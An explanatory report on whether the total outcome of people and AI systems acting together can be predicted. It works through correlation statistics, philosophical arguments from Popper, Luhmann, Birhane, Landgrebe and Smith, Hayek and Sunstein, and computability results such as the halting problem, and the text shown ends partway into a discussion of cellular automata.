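# Can the combined outcome of people working with AI be predicted?

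## What it would mean to predict people and AI together

People now make many decisions jointly with artificial intelligence (AI). A radiologist reads a scan with the help of a diagnostic program. Thousands of drivers on the same road take the route that a navigation app suggests. People's choices also affect the AI, because developers use them as data to train the next version of the software. A *combined system* is one or more people and one or more AI systems whose actions affect each other. Its *total outcome* is the result for the whole system, such as the joint accuracy of radiologist and program, a product's market share or the crash rate on a road network. Researchers disagree about how far anyone can forecast such outcomes, and some hold that it is impossible even in principle.

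People and AI together sometimes produce surprising outcomes. In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent so many drivers off congested highways and into the narrow, hilly streets of Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. *Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo et al., 2025) uses this case to illustrate the feedback loop between users and the algorithms that advise them. It measures the results of such loops at four levels: the individual user, the item (such as a product or a post), the AI model, and the whole system. According to the paper, researchers know little about the parameters that govern these loops, and therefore little about how to make predictions. This gap in current knowledge does not by itself show that prediction will remain impossible.

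### The argument in steps

Stripped down, the argument goes like this:

1. Human behaviour is hard to model.
2. The behaviour of AI systems is hard to model.
3. The total outcome depends on both, and on how they interact.
4. Therefore nobody can predict the total outcome.

Research supports these premises. In *The Impossibility of Automating Ambiguity*, the cognitive scientist Birhane (2021) draws on complexity science to describe people as "inherently unpredictable". *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) contains a theorem about an AI that learns that something in its surroundings has changed, but not exactly what. An observer who knows only the AI's past behaviour provably cannot predict what it will do next, because in the worst case the AI could interpret the change in any way.

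In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) treat AI and its surroundings as a complex system, one with many interacting components. They infer that such systems "entail inherent unpredictability" because small changes in how the components connect can have very different overall effects.

Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) give a fuller version in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, with three reasons to doubt that a very capable AI could simply predict how everyone will react to it. Large deployments create situations without precedent, so past data cannot cover them. People who expect their behaviour to be predicted may change it. And the possible combinations of actions by people, institutions and algorithms multiply too fast for anyone to model. The paper addresses a narrower case than step 4, though: a system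 that learns from historical data and then acts alone on what it has learned.

Step 4 does not follow from steps 1 to 3. It would not follow even if "hard" in the first two steps became "impossible". Steps 1 and 2 are about the members of the system and step 4 is about the whole, and step 3 only notes that the whole depends on the members somehow. What is missing is a premise about *how* the parts are connected, something like:

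- 3a. The connections are such that uncertainty about the members piles up in the total instead of cancelling out, and piles up so far that no useful forecast remains.

Kolt and colleagues quote the economist Herbert Simon's 1962 definition of a complex system, which comes close to this point but doesn't supply the premise. Simon wrote that even for someone who knows the components and the rules by which they interact, it is "not a trivial matter" to work out what the whole will be like. This is a much weaker claim than saying it is impossible. The same article also gives an example that counts against the general inference. When developers train larger AI models on more data, the models' average error falls along a fairly regular curve and so can be predicted, while the specific abilities the same models will acquire remain very hard to foresee.

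### Ten thousand users

An example shows how much depends on 3a. Suppose 10,000 people each receive advice from an AI, and each follows it with probability 0.3. Nobody can tell whether a given person will follow it, and the best guess, that they won't, is wrong three times in ten.

If people decide independently, the expected number of followers is 3,000, and the standard deviation (the typical distance between the actual and expected totals) is about 46. A forecast of "between 2,900 and 3,100" will nearly always be right. Each person's decision is as hard to predict as before, but the individual deviations mostly cancel in the total.

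The number of possible combinations matters little when forecasting the total number of followers. There are 2 to the power of 10,000 ways to divide these 10,000 people into followers and non-followers, a number with more than 3,000 digits, but the total has only 10,001 possible values and almost always falls within a narrow band.

Suppose next that the choices of any two people have a correlation of 0.05, for instance because everyone consults the same model and it is more persuasive on some days than on others. This correlation is weak enough that learning one person followed the advice raises the probability that another did only from 30% to 33.5%, a difference no one would notice from a few pairs. Yet the correlation raises the standard deviation of the total from about 46 to about 1,026. A margin of two standard deviations now runs from roughly 950 people following the advice to 5,050.

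The variance of the total, which is the square of its standard deviation, is

np(1−p)[1 + (n−1)r]

In this formula, n is the number of people, p is the probability that any one of them follows the advice, and r is the correlation between any two people's choices. If people chose independently, the variance would be np(1−p), or 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 2,100, whose square root is about 46. The bracket is the factor by which correlation multiplies that variance. It contains n−1 because each person is paired with every other person, and the correlation in each pair adds a little to the variance. With n = 10,000 and r = 0.05, the bracket is about 501, so the variance is about 1,052,000 and its square root about 1,026. *Inference for binomial probability based on dependent Bernoulli random variables* (Bakbergenuly, Kulinskaya and Morgenthaler, 2016) gives the same formula for the *share* of people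 rather than the number, and multiplying that version by n² yields this one.

A value of 0.05 is reasonable. The same statisticians cite an analysis of British general practices in which the median correlation between patients of the same practice, across 188 measures, was 0.051. A second review, of community and health services, found a median of only 0.006. These figures describe patients, not AI users, so they show only what size of correlation is ordinary among people who share an influence.

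| Correlation between any two people | Standard deviation, 10,000 people | Standard deviation, 1,000,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 46 | 458 |
| 0.006 | 358 | 35,500 |
| 0.05 | 1,026 | 102,500 |
| 1 (everyone does the same) | 4,583 | 458,300 |

When people are independent, adding more of them greatly reduces the typical error. With a million people, it is less than a twentieth of a percentage point of the population. When r = 0.05, it stays at about ten percentage points however large the population gets. So large numbers smooth out the error only when people are connected in certain ways.

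Interaction can also make a total *more* predictable. Suppose the AI allots 3,000 places on a course by lottery among 10,000 applicants. Each applicant still has a 0.3 chance, and nobody can predict who will win, but the total is always exactly 3,000. One person's success slightly lowers everyone else's chances, and this small negative correlation removes all uncertainty about the total. In this case, step 3 of the argument is true but step 4 is false.

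### Where the correlation comes from

Whether 3a holds is therefore an empirical question for each system. AI may raise correlations, since many people consult the same few models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) tested three language models from different companies (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) on 568 already settled yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

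Part of the 0.77 comes from Spiro's definition of an error as the forecast minus the outcome (1 or 0). The outcome is the same for every model, so two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any bias. The figure therefore probably overstates how alike the models are. But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports, across three datasets, that more accurate models make similar mistakes, so switching between good models may restore less independence than users expect.

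Similar models do not necessarily make the people who use them more alike. Spiro also checked whether human forecasts on Metaculus moved towards the models' forecasts, using 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT launched in November 2022. After accounting for the tendency of both people and models to move towards the truth, Spiro found no clear effect. However, the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size it estimated, and Metaculus users are unusually skilled, so the question is still open for ordinary users.

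Predicting the outcome also requires knowing the setting the models act in. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) examines a freight market in which language models make the choices, and prices, capacities and ratings respond to those choices. The models agree to an extreme degree on the first day, but whether they keep agreeing depends on the market's institutions, such as its pricing rules, and not on which models take part.

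### What counts as a prediction

So far this report has used "predict" in several senses. Polhill, Hare and colleagues (2021), in *Using Agent-Based Models for Prediction in Complex and Wicked Systems*, use a practical definition from social simulation, in which to predict is to anticipate data not yet known, reliably and with useful accuracy. Fitting a model to data the modeller has already seen does not count as prediction, and neither does one lucky hit. How accurate a forecast needs to be depends on its use. A forecast of 3,000 followers, give or take 1,000, may be good enough for buying server capacity but worthless for settling a bet.

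An *exact forecast* gives a single result, such as 3,012 people following the advice. A *probability forecast* gives the chances of different results, such as a 95% chance of a total between 2,908 and 3,092. A *pattern forecast* describes only the shape or kind of what will happen, for instance that followers will be a minority, or that congestion will get worse once enough drivers use the same app. Writers who deny that prediction is possible often have exact forecasts in mind. Trivedi and colleagues have doubts about prediction, but they describe the ways in which people, institutions and algorithms adapt to a new AI system as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". According to The Regulatory Review's *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein accepts that a powerful AI with rich data might give an accurate range of probabilities for an outcome in a complex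 system. The dispute is then about the width of that range, which Sunstein insists will never narrow much for some problems.

A forecaster who cannot predict what will happen may still be able to rule some outcomes out. Polhill and colleagues imagine someone holding many models, all of which fit the past equally well. If every model leads to the same future, prediction is as reliable as it can be. If the models lead to different futures but none leads to, say, total gridlock, the forecaster can still rule gridlock out, which may be all a city wants to know. If every future turns up in some model, but some turn up more often, the forecaster has at least weak grounds for preferring one. The exercise is certain to be useless only if every future turns up equally often. The same reasoning applies separately to individuals and to the whole system, and the answers can differ.

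### Impossible, or only out of reach

An outcome is *unpredictable in principle* if no predictor of a stated kind could predict it, however much data and computing power the predictor had. It is *unpredictable in practice* if present data, theory and computers are not enough. Polhill and colleagues illustrate the difference with a row of ten cells that update one after another in an unknown order. To work out the chances of each result after ten rounds, a computer would have to check about 4 × 10⁶⁵ possible orderings. No computer will ever do that, but it is possible in principle because the number is finite. They think most claims of impossibility in complex systems are about impossibility in practice.

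Polhill and colleagues regard novelty as the worse problem. If a system starts producing kinds of behaviour it has never shown before, its past records give no reason to prefer one account of the new behaviour over another, and extra computing power doesn't help. Novelty also seems the more serious problem for combined systems of people and AI, because new AI models keep arriving. However, it affects long-range forecasts most, and Polhill and colleagues leave room for short-term prediction and for detecting when the old regime is breaking down.

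A system is *deterministic* if its present state fixes its future, and *predictable* if someone can work that future out. Weather models are deterministic, but tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until the forecast is useless. A system can also be predictable in aggregate without being deterministic. Xu, Bi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Predictability of Complex Systems* that researchers can often derive the overall statistical law by which a complex system responds to disturbances, even though they cannot predict its response to any single one. The 10,000 users fit this description. The figures of 46 and 1,026 would be the same whether each choice is truly random or fully fixed by facts the forecaster lacks, so they don't depend on whether people have free will.

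### Good odds and explained differences

Two measures of success are easy to confuse. *Calibration* is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. For example, when a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. *Variance explained*, usually written R², is the share of the variation in outcomes that a predictor accounts for. It runs from 0, when the predictor does no better than always guessing the average, to 1, when it makes no errors.

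A forecaster can predict averages very well and individual outcomes badly. In *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*, Martin, Hofman and colleagues (2016) describe an earlier model of how far posts spread on Twitter. Its predictions matched average outcomes almost perfectly (R² of about 0.98), but it explained only about a third of the variance between individual posts. Their own best model, which used far more data about users, content and past performance, explained less than half.

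The unexplained part could reflect poor data and models, or luck that no forecaster could remove, as in the roll of a die. A low R² alone isn't enough to tell which. So Martin and colleagues also simulated the spread of posts on an artificial network, where they could give the forecaster perfect knowledge. The forecaster could then predict much better, but only if the posts were all of similar quality. Small errors in judging quality sharply lowered the best possible accuracy. The amount of luck in a system therefore depends partly on what the forecaster can know beforehand.

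A forecaster who gives each of the 10,000 users a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but explains none of the variance between people. Suppose the correlation of 0.05 between users arises entirely because the model is more persuasive on some days, and that people decide independently on any given day. The company that runs the model knows each day's rate, while an outsider knows only the long-run average. The standard deviation of the total is then 1,026 for the outsider and about 45 for the company. Knowing the daily rate explains only 5% of the variance in what individuals do, but 99.8% of the variance in the daily totals.

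### Three questions to put to any result

A theorem or an experiment about predicting combined systems means little until we know which outcome is being predicted, in how much detail, and by whom. Predicting the followers' names is a different task from predicting their number, and success with one does not imply success with the other. Probabilities and patterns may still be predictable when a result rules out exact forecasts. An outside observer may lack the one fact, such as today's rate, that makes the total easy to forecast. A participant may have that fact, but has to predict a system that includes the participant's own next move. Publishing a forecast adds a further difficulty, because people may read it and act on it.

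## Arguments that a society cannot be reduced to an algorithm

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer can carry out step by step. To reduce a society to an algorithm, we would need a way to derive what the whole society does from its members' behaviour and the rules by which they interact. Several philosophers and social scientists think nobody will ever find one. Their reasons differ considerably and, if correct, would rule out very different kinds of prediction.

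### Knowledge that nobody has yet

The philosopher Popper (1972) gives the best-known argument in a preface, dated 1957, to *La miseria del historicismo*, the Spanish edition of *The Poverty of Historicism*. He argues that the growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that nobody can predict by scientific methods how scientific knowledge will grow. He concludes that nobody can predict the course of history, and that a theory of history modelled on theoretical physics is impossible. His target was *historicism*, his name for the view that social science exists mainly to predict history by finding its laws.

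The argument depends on its second step, which Popper supports in two ways. The first is informal and close to a definition. As quoted by naimisha_forest in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, Popper writes that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". The blog illustrates this with the internet. If someone in 1957 had clearly understood what it was and how it would work, they would already have had the knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery.

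The preface also sketches Popper's formal proof that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A predictor that tries will get its answer only after the event. Popper extends this to groups of predictors that predict one another, and so to whole societies.

*Popper and the Course of History*, published in Mises Wire, objects to the informal version. If "future knowledge" means knowledge that nobody has now, then by definition nobody has it now, but it doesn't follow that there will be any. Similarly, students can't know the right answer to a question they don't know the answer to, but this doesn't show that they will miss any exam questions, because the exam may contain no such questions. The article accepts, based on the past record, that people will probably go on making discoveries no one foresaw, but Popper wanted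 to derive that conclusion from logic.

Forecasters can also predict the general form of a discovery without being able to make it. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to build one. Kolt and colleagues describe a similar case, in which larger AI models have a predictable average error but unexpected abilities. The pace of discovery may therefore be easier to forecast than its content, and forecasting the pace is enough for some purposes.

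The formal version of Popper's argument applies only to a system that predicts its own results, so it doesn't rule out a company forecasting its customers' purchases. But if the customers ask the company's AI what to buy, the company has to predict its own AI's answers to forecast their purchases, and Popper's problem applies again.

Popper himself limits the conclusion. Economists can still test a theory by predicting that certain events will follow under certain conditions. He rules out predicting historical events only to the extent that the growth of knowledge influences them. That influence is small for next year's number of births but can be large for the hotel trade. According to *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?* in Communications of the ACM, investors and lodging experts in the mid-2000s dismissed the idea behind Airbnb, and there were no data at the time to suggest they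 were wrong. A forecast built on past hotel bookings would have missed the company.

The same article concludes that AI, which learns from past data, will do badly wherever knowledge is growing. Part of its evidence is out of date, because it consists of letter sequences and word puzzles that language models from 2024 and earlier got wrong. AI systems have since made discoveries of their own, but this doesn't help forecasters much, because to predict a society they must now also predict what AI systems will discover.

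### Organisations with a memory

An organisation may respond differently to the same event from one year to the next, even when nobody discovers anything. Lohse (2025) explains in *Social Emergence and Unpredictability* that the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann saw this as a limit to prediction. Luhmann adopted the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster's distinction between a *trivial machine*, which always turns the same input into the same output, and a *non-trivial machine*, whose output also depends on an internal state that changes with each operation.

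Suppose a committee funds every proposal it receives unless it funded the previous two. Its decisions look capricious to an applicant who sees only the proposals, because it accepts one and rejects another just like it. But an observer who knows the rule and the last two decisions can predict the next one perfectly, and someone who doesn't know the rule can use last year's totals to forecast that the committee will fund two-thirds of this year's proposals. Memory makes a system's input a poor guide to its output, but it doesn't necessarily make the individual decisions or their total hard to predict.

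Real organisations are harder to predict. How a company reacts to a tax reform depends on its goals, its staff structure and its channels of communication, all of which come from earlier decisions. Luhmann thought that outsiders could never know this structure in enough detail to predict the reaction. Lohse asks whether this is *strong emergence*, the claim that a whole has features that nobody could predict even from complete knowledge of its parts. Strictly speaking it isn't, because Luhmann's argument depends on our knowledge being incomplete. Lohse still counts it as an argument for strong emergence, to avoid dismissing it because of a definition.

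His first answer is that researchers can investigate an organisation's past, interview key staff and read the internal guidelines. This may be slow and tedious, but he sees nothing that makes it impossible. A defender of Luhmann can then point instead to the members' minds, which no one observes directly and which have long histories of their own.

Lohse replies that social scientists rarely try to look inside minds. Some reconstruct people's motives from surveys, interviews and their circumstances. Others rely on patterns that recur across organisations, such as how formal structures adapt to their surroundings. He maintains that either approach lets them say roughly which developments are likely. This is plausible, but he names theories and research methods without giving a success rate for any forecast, so it is not yet clear how accurate these rough predictions are.

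### Chaos and the Berlin Wall

The philosopher Achim Stephan, whom Lohse discusses, gives an example of chaos in society, where tiny differences, such as who answers a question and how, can completely change a political system's course. At a press conference in November 1989, a spokesman for East Germany's ruling party improvised an answer. The Berlin Wall opened that night, and within a year the country had ceased to exist.

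In mathematics *chaos* means something more specific. A chaotic system is deterministic and non-linear (its effects are not proportional to their causes), and it has *sensitive dependence on initial conditions*: two starting points that differ by an arbitrarily small amount soon lead to very different futures. While the difference is still small, it grows roughly as

d(t) ≈ d(0) × e^(λt)

Here d(0) is the difference at the start, d(t) is the difference after time t, and λ is a positive number that sets how fast errors grow. The formula implies that better measurement extends a forecast only a little. One example is the rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). An error in the starting value doubles at each step on average, so an error of one millionth makes the forecast useless after about 20 steps. Measuring the starting value a thousand times more precisely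 adds only about ten steps.

The Berlin example shows a small cause with a large effect, which is not the same as chaos. One more drop may burst a full dam, but the water level behind it was regular until then. Lohse points out that to establish chaos, Stephan would need equations that describe the political system adequately and have sensitive dependence in the technical sense, whereas he has only a suggestive story.

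Lohse doubts that anyone could easily supply the equations. It is unclear whether the system was East Germany, both Germanies or the whole Cold War, and which variables would describe it. There are hardly any long, clean series of measurements. Outside events also constantly disturb societies, so a sudden change may have come from outside rather than from the system's own dynamics. Researchers dispute whether there is chaos even in stock markets, where the data are far better. Lohse therefore leaves the question open. He also grants that real chaos would be a barrier in principle for human scientists, whose instruments are limited.

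Proof that a society was chaotic would rule out exact long-range forecasts, but its averages might still be predictable. For example, repeatedly applying the rule 4x(1 − x) to a number between 0 and 1 produces a chaotic sequence, whose thousandth value can't be predicted unless the starting value is known with extreme precision. Yet from almost any starting point, a third of the values in the long run lie below 0.25, a third between 0.25 and 0.75, and a third above 0.75.

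In Stephan's example, too, predictability depends largely on what we ask. Hardly anyone could have predicted which night the Wall would open, but the press conference has little bearing on whether a well-informed observer could have foreseen that autumn that the regime was in serious trouble.

### Laws that hold only for groups

The British philosopher C. D. Broad offered a purer case for strong emergence in 1925. According to Lohse, Broad thought that someone could know everything about components A, B and C, alone and in every other combination, and still be unable to deduce how A, B and C behave together in a new arrangement. The only way to find out would be to make the combination and observe it. The law connecting the parts to the whole would then be a basic fact of nature, with no deeper explanation.

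Broad's main example was chemistry. Chemists at the time had to discover the properties of each new compound by experiment, and Broad thought they always would. But from the late 1920s physicists used quantum theory to derive some key properties of chemical bonds, at least approximately, from the properties of atoms. The obstacle had largely been the incomplete physics of Broad's day.

Societies might still obey laws of this kind. For example, a law about ministries might not follow from anything we could learn about civil servants. Lohse accepts that this is possible in theory but thinks no one can make the case at present. Broad's argument was persuasive because chemists knew a great deal about atoms and still couldn't predict the properties of compounds. Social scientists know far less about individuals, so ordinary ignorance is enough to explain why they fail to predict a group. For the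 same reason, nobody can currently show that group-level laws do reduce to facts about individuals.

Lohse's reply to the argument from hidden internal states depends almost entirely on counting rough predictions as predictions. He says he treats a forecast as good enough if it helps to explain a development and gets it right with better than average probability, and he knows that critics may find this too generous to the reductionist. If predictions must be detailed, this reply fails, because Lohse agrees that no one can predict an organisation's behaviour in detail. But by that standard evolutionary biology and weather forecasting would also fail at prediction, and there would be strong emergence wherever we can't predict the details. His replies about chaos and group-level laws don't depend on the standard in this way, because there he objects that the evidence is missing.

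### How large a model has to be

In the doctoral thesis *Automating Ambiguity*, Birhane (2021) comes closest to arguing that a society cannot be reduced to an algorithm. Birhane argues that more data and computing power would not make people predictable, because people and social systems are "unpredictable in principle". The reason comes from the South African philosopher Paul Cilliers, who held that "complexity cannot be compressed". If he is right, a proper model of a complex system has to be as complex as the system itself. A simpler model leaves something out, and because the system's parts interact, what is left out may matter.

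If Cilliers is right about perfect models, a perfect model of a city would have to be at least as complicated as the city. Such a model would be extremely expensive and perhaps useless, but this doesn't show that one is impossible. More importantly, most forecasts don't need a perfect model. In the example of the 10,000 users, two numbers (the 0.3 and the correlation) were enough to work out how far the total was likely to stray from 3,000, even though they left out almost everything about the users.

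Birhane similarly argues that a portrait can serve as a model of a human being for remembering a friend, a shop mannequin for buying clothes, and a pig for studying biology. Each is incomplete but good enough for its purpose.

Birhane's second reason is that social systems have no natural boundary. Modellers must decide what to include, and they can never be certain that they have included everything important. This is true, and a good reason to distrust confident forecasters. But a model can work well even if nobody is certain that it is complete, and forecasters can measure how well it works by testing it on new cases.

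Birhane's claim is narrower than the phrase "unpredictable in principle" suggests. Birhane accepts that people have habits, that social norms keep behaviour fairly stable, and that we may be able to predict even a single person's "general dynamics" under certain conditions and for a limited time. Birhane calls it impossible only to predict a specific action precisely. Much of the thesis is about what happens when institutions sort people by such predictions anyway. The stable patterns in the data include old injustices, so a forecast can be accurate because unfair treatment has continued. This is a strong objection to some uses of prediction, and it would be much weaker without those patterns.

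### When the average over time goes wrong

Jobst Landgrebe, an AI entrepreneur, and the philosopher Barry Smith have the most ambitious argument. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, set out to prove that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as intelligent as a human being, is impossible for mathematical reasons. In outline:

1. The only way to build an AGI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
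2. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system.
4. The human brain and nervous system form a complex system.
5. Therefore an AGI is impossible.

The conclusion is about what machines can do, whereas step 3 is about what mathematicians can model. Step 3 applies to societies as well as brains, because Landgrebe and Smith describe human societies as "complex systems of complex systems". If step 3 is true, nobody can model a society in the required sense either, regardless of what machines can do.

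*Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) rests step 3 largely on the idea of ergodicity. A process is *ergodic* if one history, followed for long enough, gives the same average as all possible histories taken together. When a process is not ergodic, data from its past can mislead us about its future. This is a problem for machine learning, because a model's error on past data is a fair estimate of its future error only if the past and future data come from the same source. Landgrebe and Smith hold that human life never meets this condition.

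They illustrate the idea with a gamble described by the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average wealth of all players grows by 5% a round, since (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. But a player who wins and loses equally often gets poorer by about 5% a round, since √(1.5 × 0.6) is about 0.949.

The gamble shows that a non-ergodic process can still have a predictable group outcome. Suppose 10,000 people each start with $100 and play 100 rounds independently. The median player ends with 52 cents. A player needs at least 56 wins to finish ahead, and the probability of that is 13.6%. About 1,356 people will finish ahead, so a forecast of "between 1,290 and 1,425" will be right about 95% of the time.

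A forecast of the players' total wealth, by contrast, would be worthless. The expected total is about $131 million, but most of that comes from runs of 70 or more wins, which probably none of the 10,000 players will have, and the standard deviation is about 46 times the expected value. The same non-ergodic process therefore produces one combined outcome that is easy to predict and another that can't be usefully predicted.

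Landgrebe and Smith warn that such a simple example doesn't carry over to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. They may be right, but then their argument depends on the missing regularity, and someone has to show that it is missing for each outcome we care about. Similarly, they argue that when the future differs from the past, a machine learning model's good results on past data don't guarantee good results later. A model may still work without a guarantee, as models often do when the change is small.

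### What machines were not supposed to manage

Landgrebe and Smith made concrete predictions about machines that we can compare with what has happened. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they chose dialogue as the test. An AGI would have to talk with a person about an open-ended range of subjects, without the person having to make special efforts because the partner was a machine. They listed three "insurmountable hurdles": no known type of mathematical model fits dialogue, there could never be enough training data, and much of what speakers mean never appears in their words. Their book repeats the claim that machines cannot master conversation, says the same of moral behaviour, and denies that machines will ever reach even the general cognitive level of crows.

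In 2026 people talk with language models about almost anything, in ordinary language and at length, so the hurdles were not insurmountable. One technical reason given in 2019 for thinking they were is that dialogue lacks the *Markov property*, meaning that what comes next depends on more than the immediately preceding state. This is correct, but a language model does not depend on that property, because it predicts the next word from the whole conversation so far, up to some maximum length.

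The predictions about novelty have been no more accurate. Landgrebe and Smith still expect machines to fail on material absent from their training data, but AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades, and no training text contained those proofs. AI agents also often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

Landgrebe and Smith answer that benchmark scores exaggerate what AI can do. They cite OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that a strong model had failed to solve consistently in a well-known programming test. OpenAI found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems, and signs that several companies' models had been trained on some of the answers. Leaked answers inflate scores, but some of the flaws were tests that rejected correct solutions, which made the model look worse than it was. The objection doesn't apply to a new proof of an open problem,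 which has no answer key to leak. Landgrebe and Smith also deny that machines could have a will or consciousness, but performance tests can't settle that question.

Even if machines can match people at tasks that were supposed to require an emulated brain, the claim about society may be logically unaffected. The simplest repair is to give up step 1, since language models learned to converse from text, without anybody modelling a nervous system. Step 3 could still be true. A chatbot can also give a sensible reply without being able to predict what a particular person would have replied.

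But the reasons for believing step 3 are much weaker now. In 2019 Landgrebe and Smith argued that no program could master dialogue because there can be no mathematical model of it. Such programs now exist. Either they contain a good enough model of a complex process, or they work without one. Either way, we cannot infer from a system's complexity that applying computation to it is futile.

Landgrebe and Smith (2023) also concede, in *Why machines do not understand*, that machines can partially emulate complex systems, and they compare these emulations to weather forecasts. A forecast of a society that was as good as a weather forecast would be useful. A footnote in their book lists models of certain features of infectious diseases among the exceptions to their pessimism about biology, and epidemics spread through contact between people. In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith say that the dynamics of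 a complex system may be computable once known, but they claim that no one will ever obtain the equations, the parameters and the starting conditions.

Landgrebe and Smith have reviewed the known kinds of model, found each inadequate, and are confident that later kinds will fail too. That is a claim about future knowledge, and they have no theorem to support it. They compare the outlook to that for a perpetual motion machine and say that success would take discoveries more far-reaching than the calculus. They may be right, but if Popper is also right, nobody can know today what mathematicians or their machines will find. Their argument gives reason to doubt that anyone will soon have a complete model of a society, but it doesn't follow that no one can usefully predict a total outcome.

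### Planning with better data

The dispute has practical consequences for economic planning. In a 1964 essay on complex phenomena, the economist Friedrich Hayek, a leading opponent of state planning, distinguished between predicting a *pattern* and predicting *particulars*. His model was the theory of natural selection. Biologists can't use it to predict which species will appear next, but they can use it to rule things out, such as horses suddenly giving birth to foals with wings. Hayek thought economists could likewise predict the general kind of order that would arise under given conditions, but would never have all the facts needed to calculate individual prices and quantities.

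Sunstein has revived the argument against those who hope that AI will finally make planning work. According to The Regulatory Review, he takes from Hayek's essay the "very strong" claim that in a complex enough system, it is an "actual impossibility" to understand why events happened or to predict what comes next. His examples include a coin flip, the life outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge, and romance. Whether two people fall in love may depend on that morning's weather or something in their childhoods, and predicting it would take a nearly limitless amount of data.

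These examples all concern individual cases. No AI can predict a single coin flip, but the number of heads in 10,000 flips is easy to forecast. The number of followers is predictable for the same reason when users decide independently. A planner needs to know roughly how many homes couples will want next year, not who will fall in love. Sunstein's argument is therefore strongest where planners have to get individual cases right, and it applies to totals only if people's choices are linked strongly enough. Sunstein does mention social influence as one reason cultural and political outcomes are so hard to predict.

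He also concedes that AI might predict even the most complex phenomena if it could "know everything about everything". He thinks AI will fail because it doesn't have enough data. So although he talks of impossibility, he is arguing that these phenomena are unpredictable in practice, and better data could in principle change that.

The optimists' best argument starts from that concession. A forecaster seldom needs to know everything, and sometimes one missing fact accounts for most of the error. For the 10,000 users, that fact was how persuasive the model was on the day. Today's planners could draw daily on records of payments, stocks and deliveries that no planner had in 1964. They also wouldn't have to forecast years ahead. A planner who forecasts next week's demand for bread and corrects the figure every week keeps errors from building up. Large retailers already manage their own stock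 much this way.

This answer works best for goods that people buy repeatedly under stable conditions. It works less well for products that don't exist yet, because there are no records of demand for them, and here Popper's argument supports Hayek's. A planner can learn what people want from records of prices and sales because people chose freely and had to pay for their choices. But once a plan sets the prices and quantities, the records mostly reflect the plan. Firms that know how the planner uses their figures also have a reason to change what they report.

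## What the theory of computation rules out

The philosophical arguments that nobody can reduce a society to an algorithm mostly lack proofs. Computer science has proofs that some predictions are impossible, even for very simple, fully deterministic machines. But these theorems rule out less than they first appear to, and they don't show that predicting the combined outcome of millions of people using AI is hopeless.

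### Questions without a deadline

Some computer programs eventually stop, while others run for ever. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will stop when run on that input. Computer scientists call this task the *halting problem*.

To prove this, suppose someone had written a perfect checker. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code and does the opposite of the result. It loops for ever if the result is "stops", and it stops if the result is "runs for ever". Either result is wrong, so a perfect checker can't exist. Popper's argument about a predictor that tries to predict itself works in a similar way.

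Henry Gordon Rice generalised the result in 1953. *Rice's theorem* concerns properties of what a program computes, as opposed to how its code is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has it. For example, no checker can always tell whether a program would ever output the number 7, or whether two programs compute the same function. So no method can correctly decide, for every AI program, whether any input will ever produce a certain reply.

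These questions have no time limit, whereas forecasts usually do. We can find out whether a program stops within a million steps by running it for a million steps. Even without a time limit, the theorems rule out only a single method that works for every program. Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, points out that scientists may still have many methods that each work for a broad class of cases.

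Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) worked within these limits in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*. They ran all 2,985,984 machines of one simple type on 21 inputs each, stopped every run after 1,000 steps, and treated two machines as computing the same function if their results agreed on all 21 inputs. Where a run had not finished, they used a second program to guess the missing result from the others. Given 3, 6, 9, 12, a gap, 18 and 21, it filled in 15, though such guesses can be wrong.

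Turing's theorem also assumes unlimited memory. A deterministic computer with n bits of memory and no outside input has at most 2ⁿ states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. In principle, an observer could wait to see which. With just 1,000 bits, the number of states has 302 digits, so the question is unanswerable in practice, even though Turing's theorem doesn't rule out an answer.

These theorems are about algorithms, so they apply to a society as a whole only if it is an algorithm. Even then, they don't rule out forecasts of what will happen by a set date.

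### No shortcut

Running a program to see what it does may take too long to be useful, so a forecaster would like a faster way to predict the result. *Cellular automata* are simple programs in which to look for one. In the simplest kind, one of 256 fixed rules turns a row of black and white cells into the next row, setting each cell's new colour from its own colour and those of its two neighbours.

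Working out the thousandth row of rule 158 step by step, starting from one black cell, takes about a million cell updates. But the rows follow a pattern, so anyone who knows it can write that row down directly as three black cells and a white one, repeated 500 times, then one more black cell. Rule 30 produces a random-looking triangle from the same start. Nobody had found such a pattern for it when Wolfram (2019), in *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, offered a prize for settling whether computing the nth cell of its central column takes at least about n steps of work.

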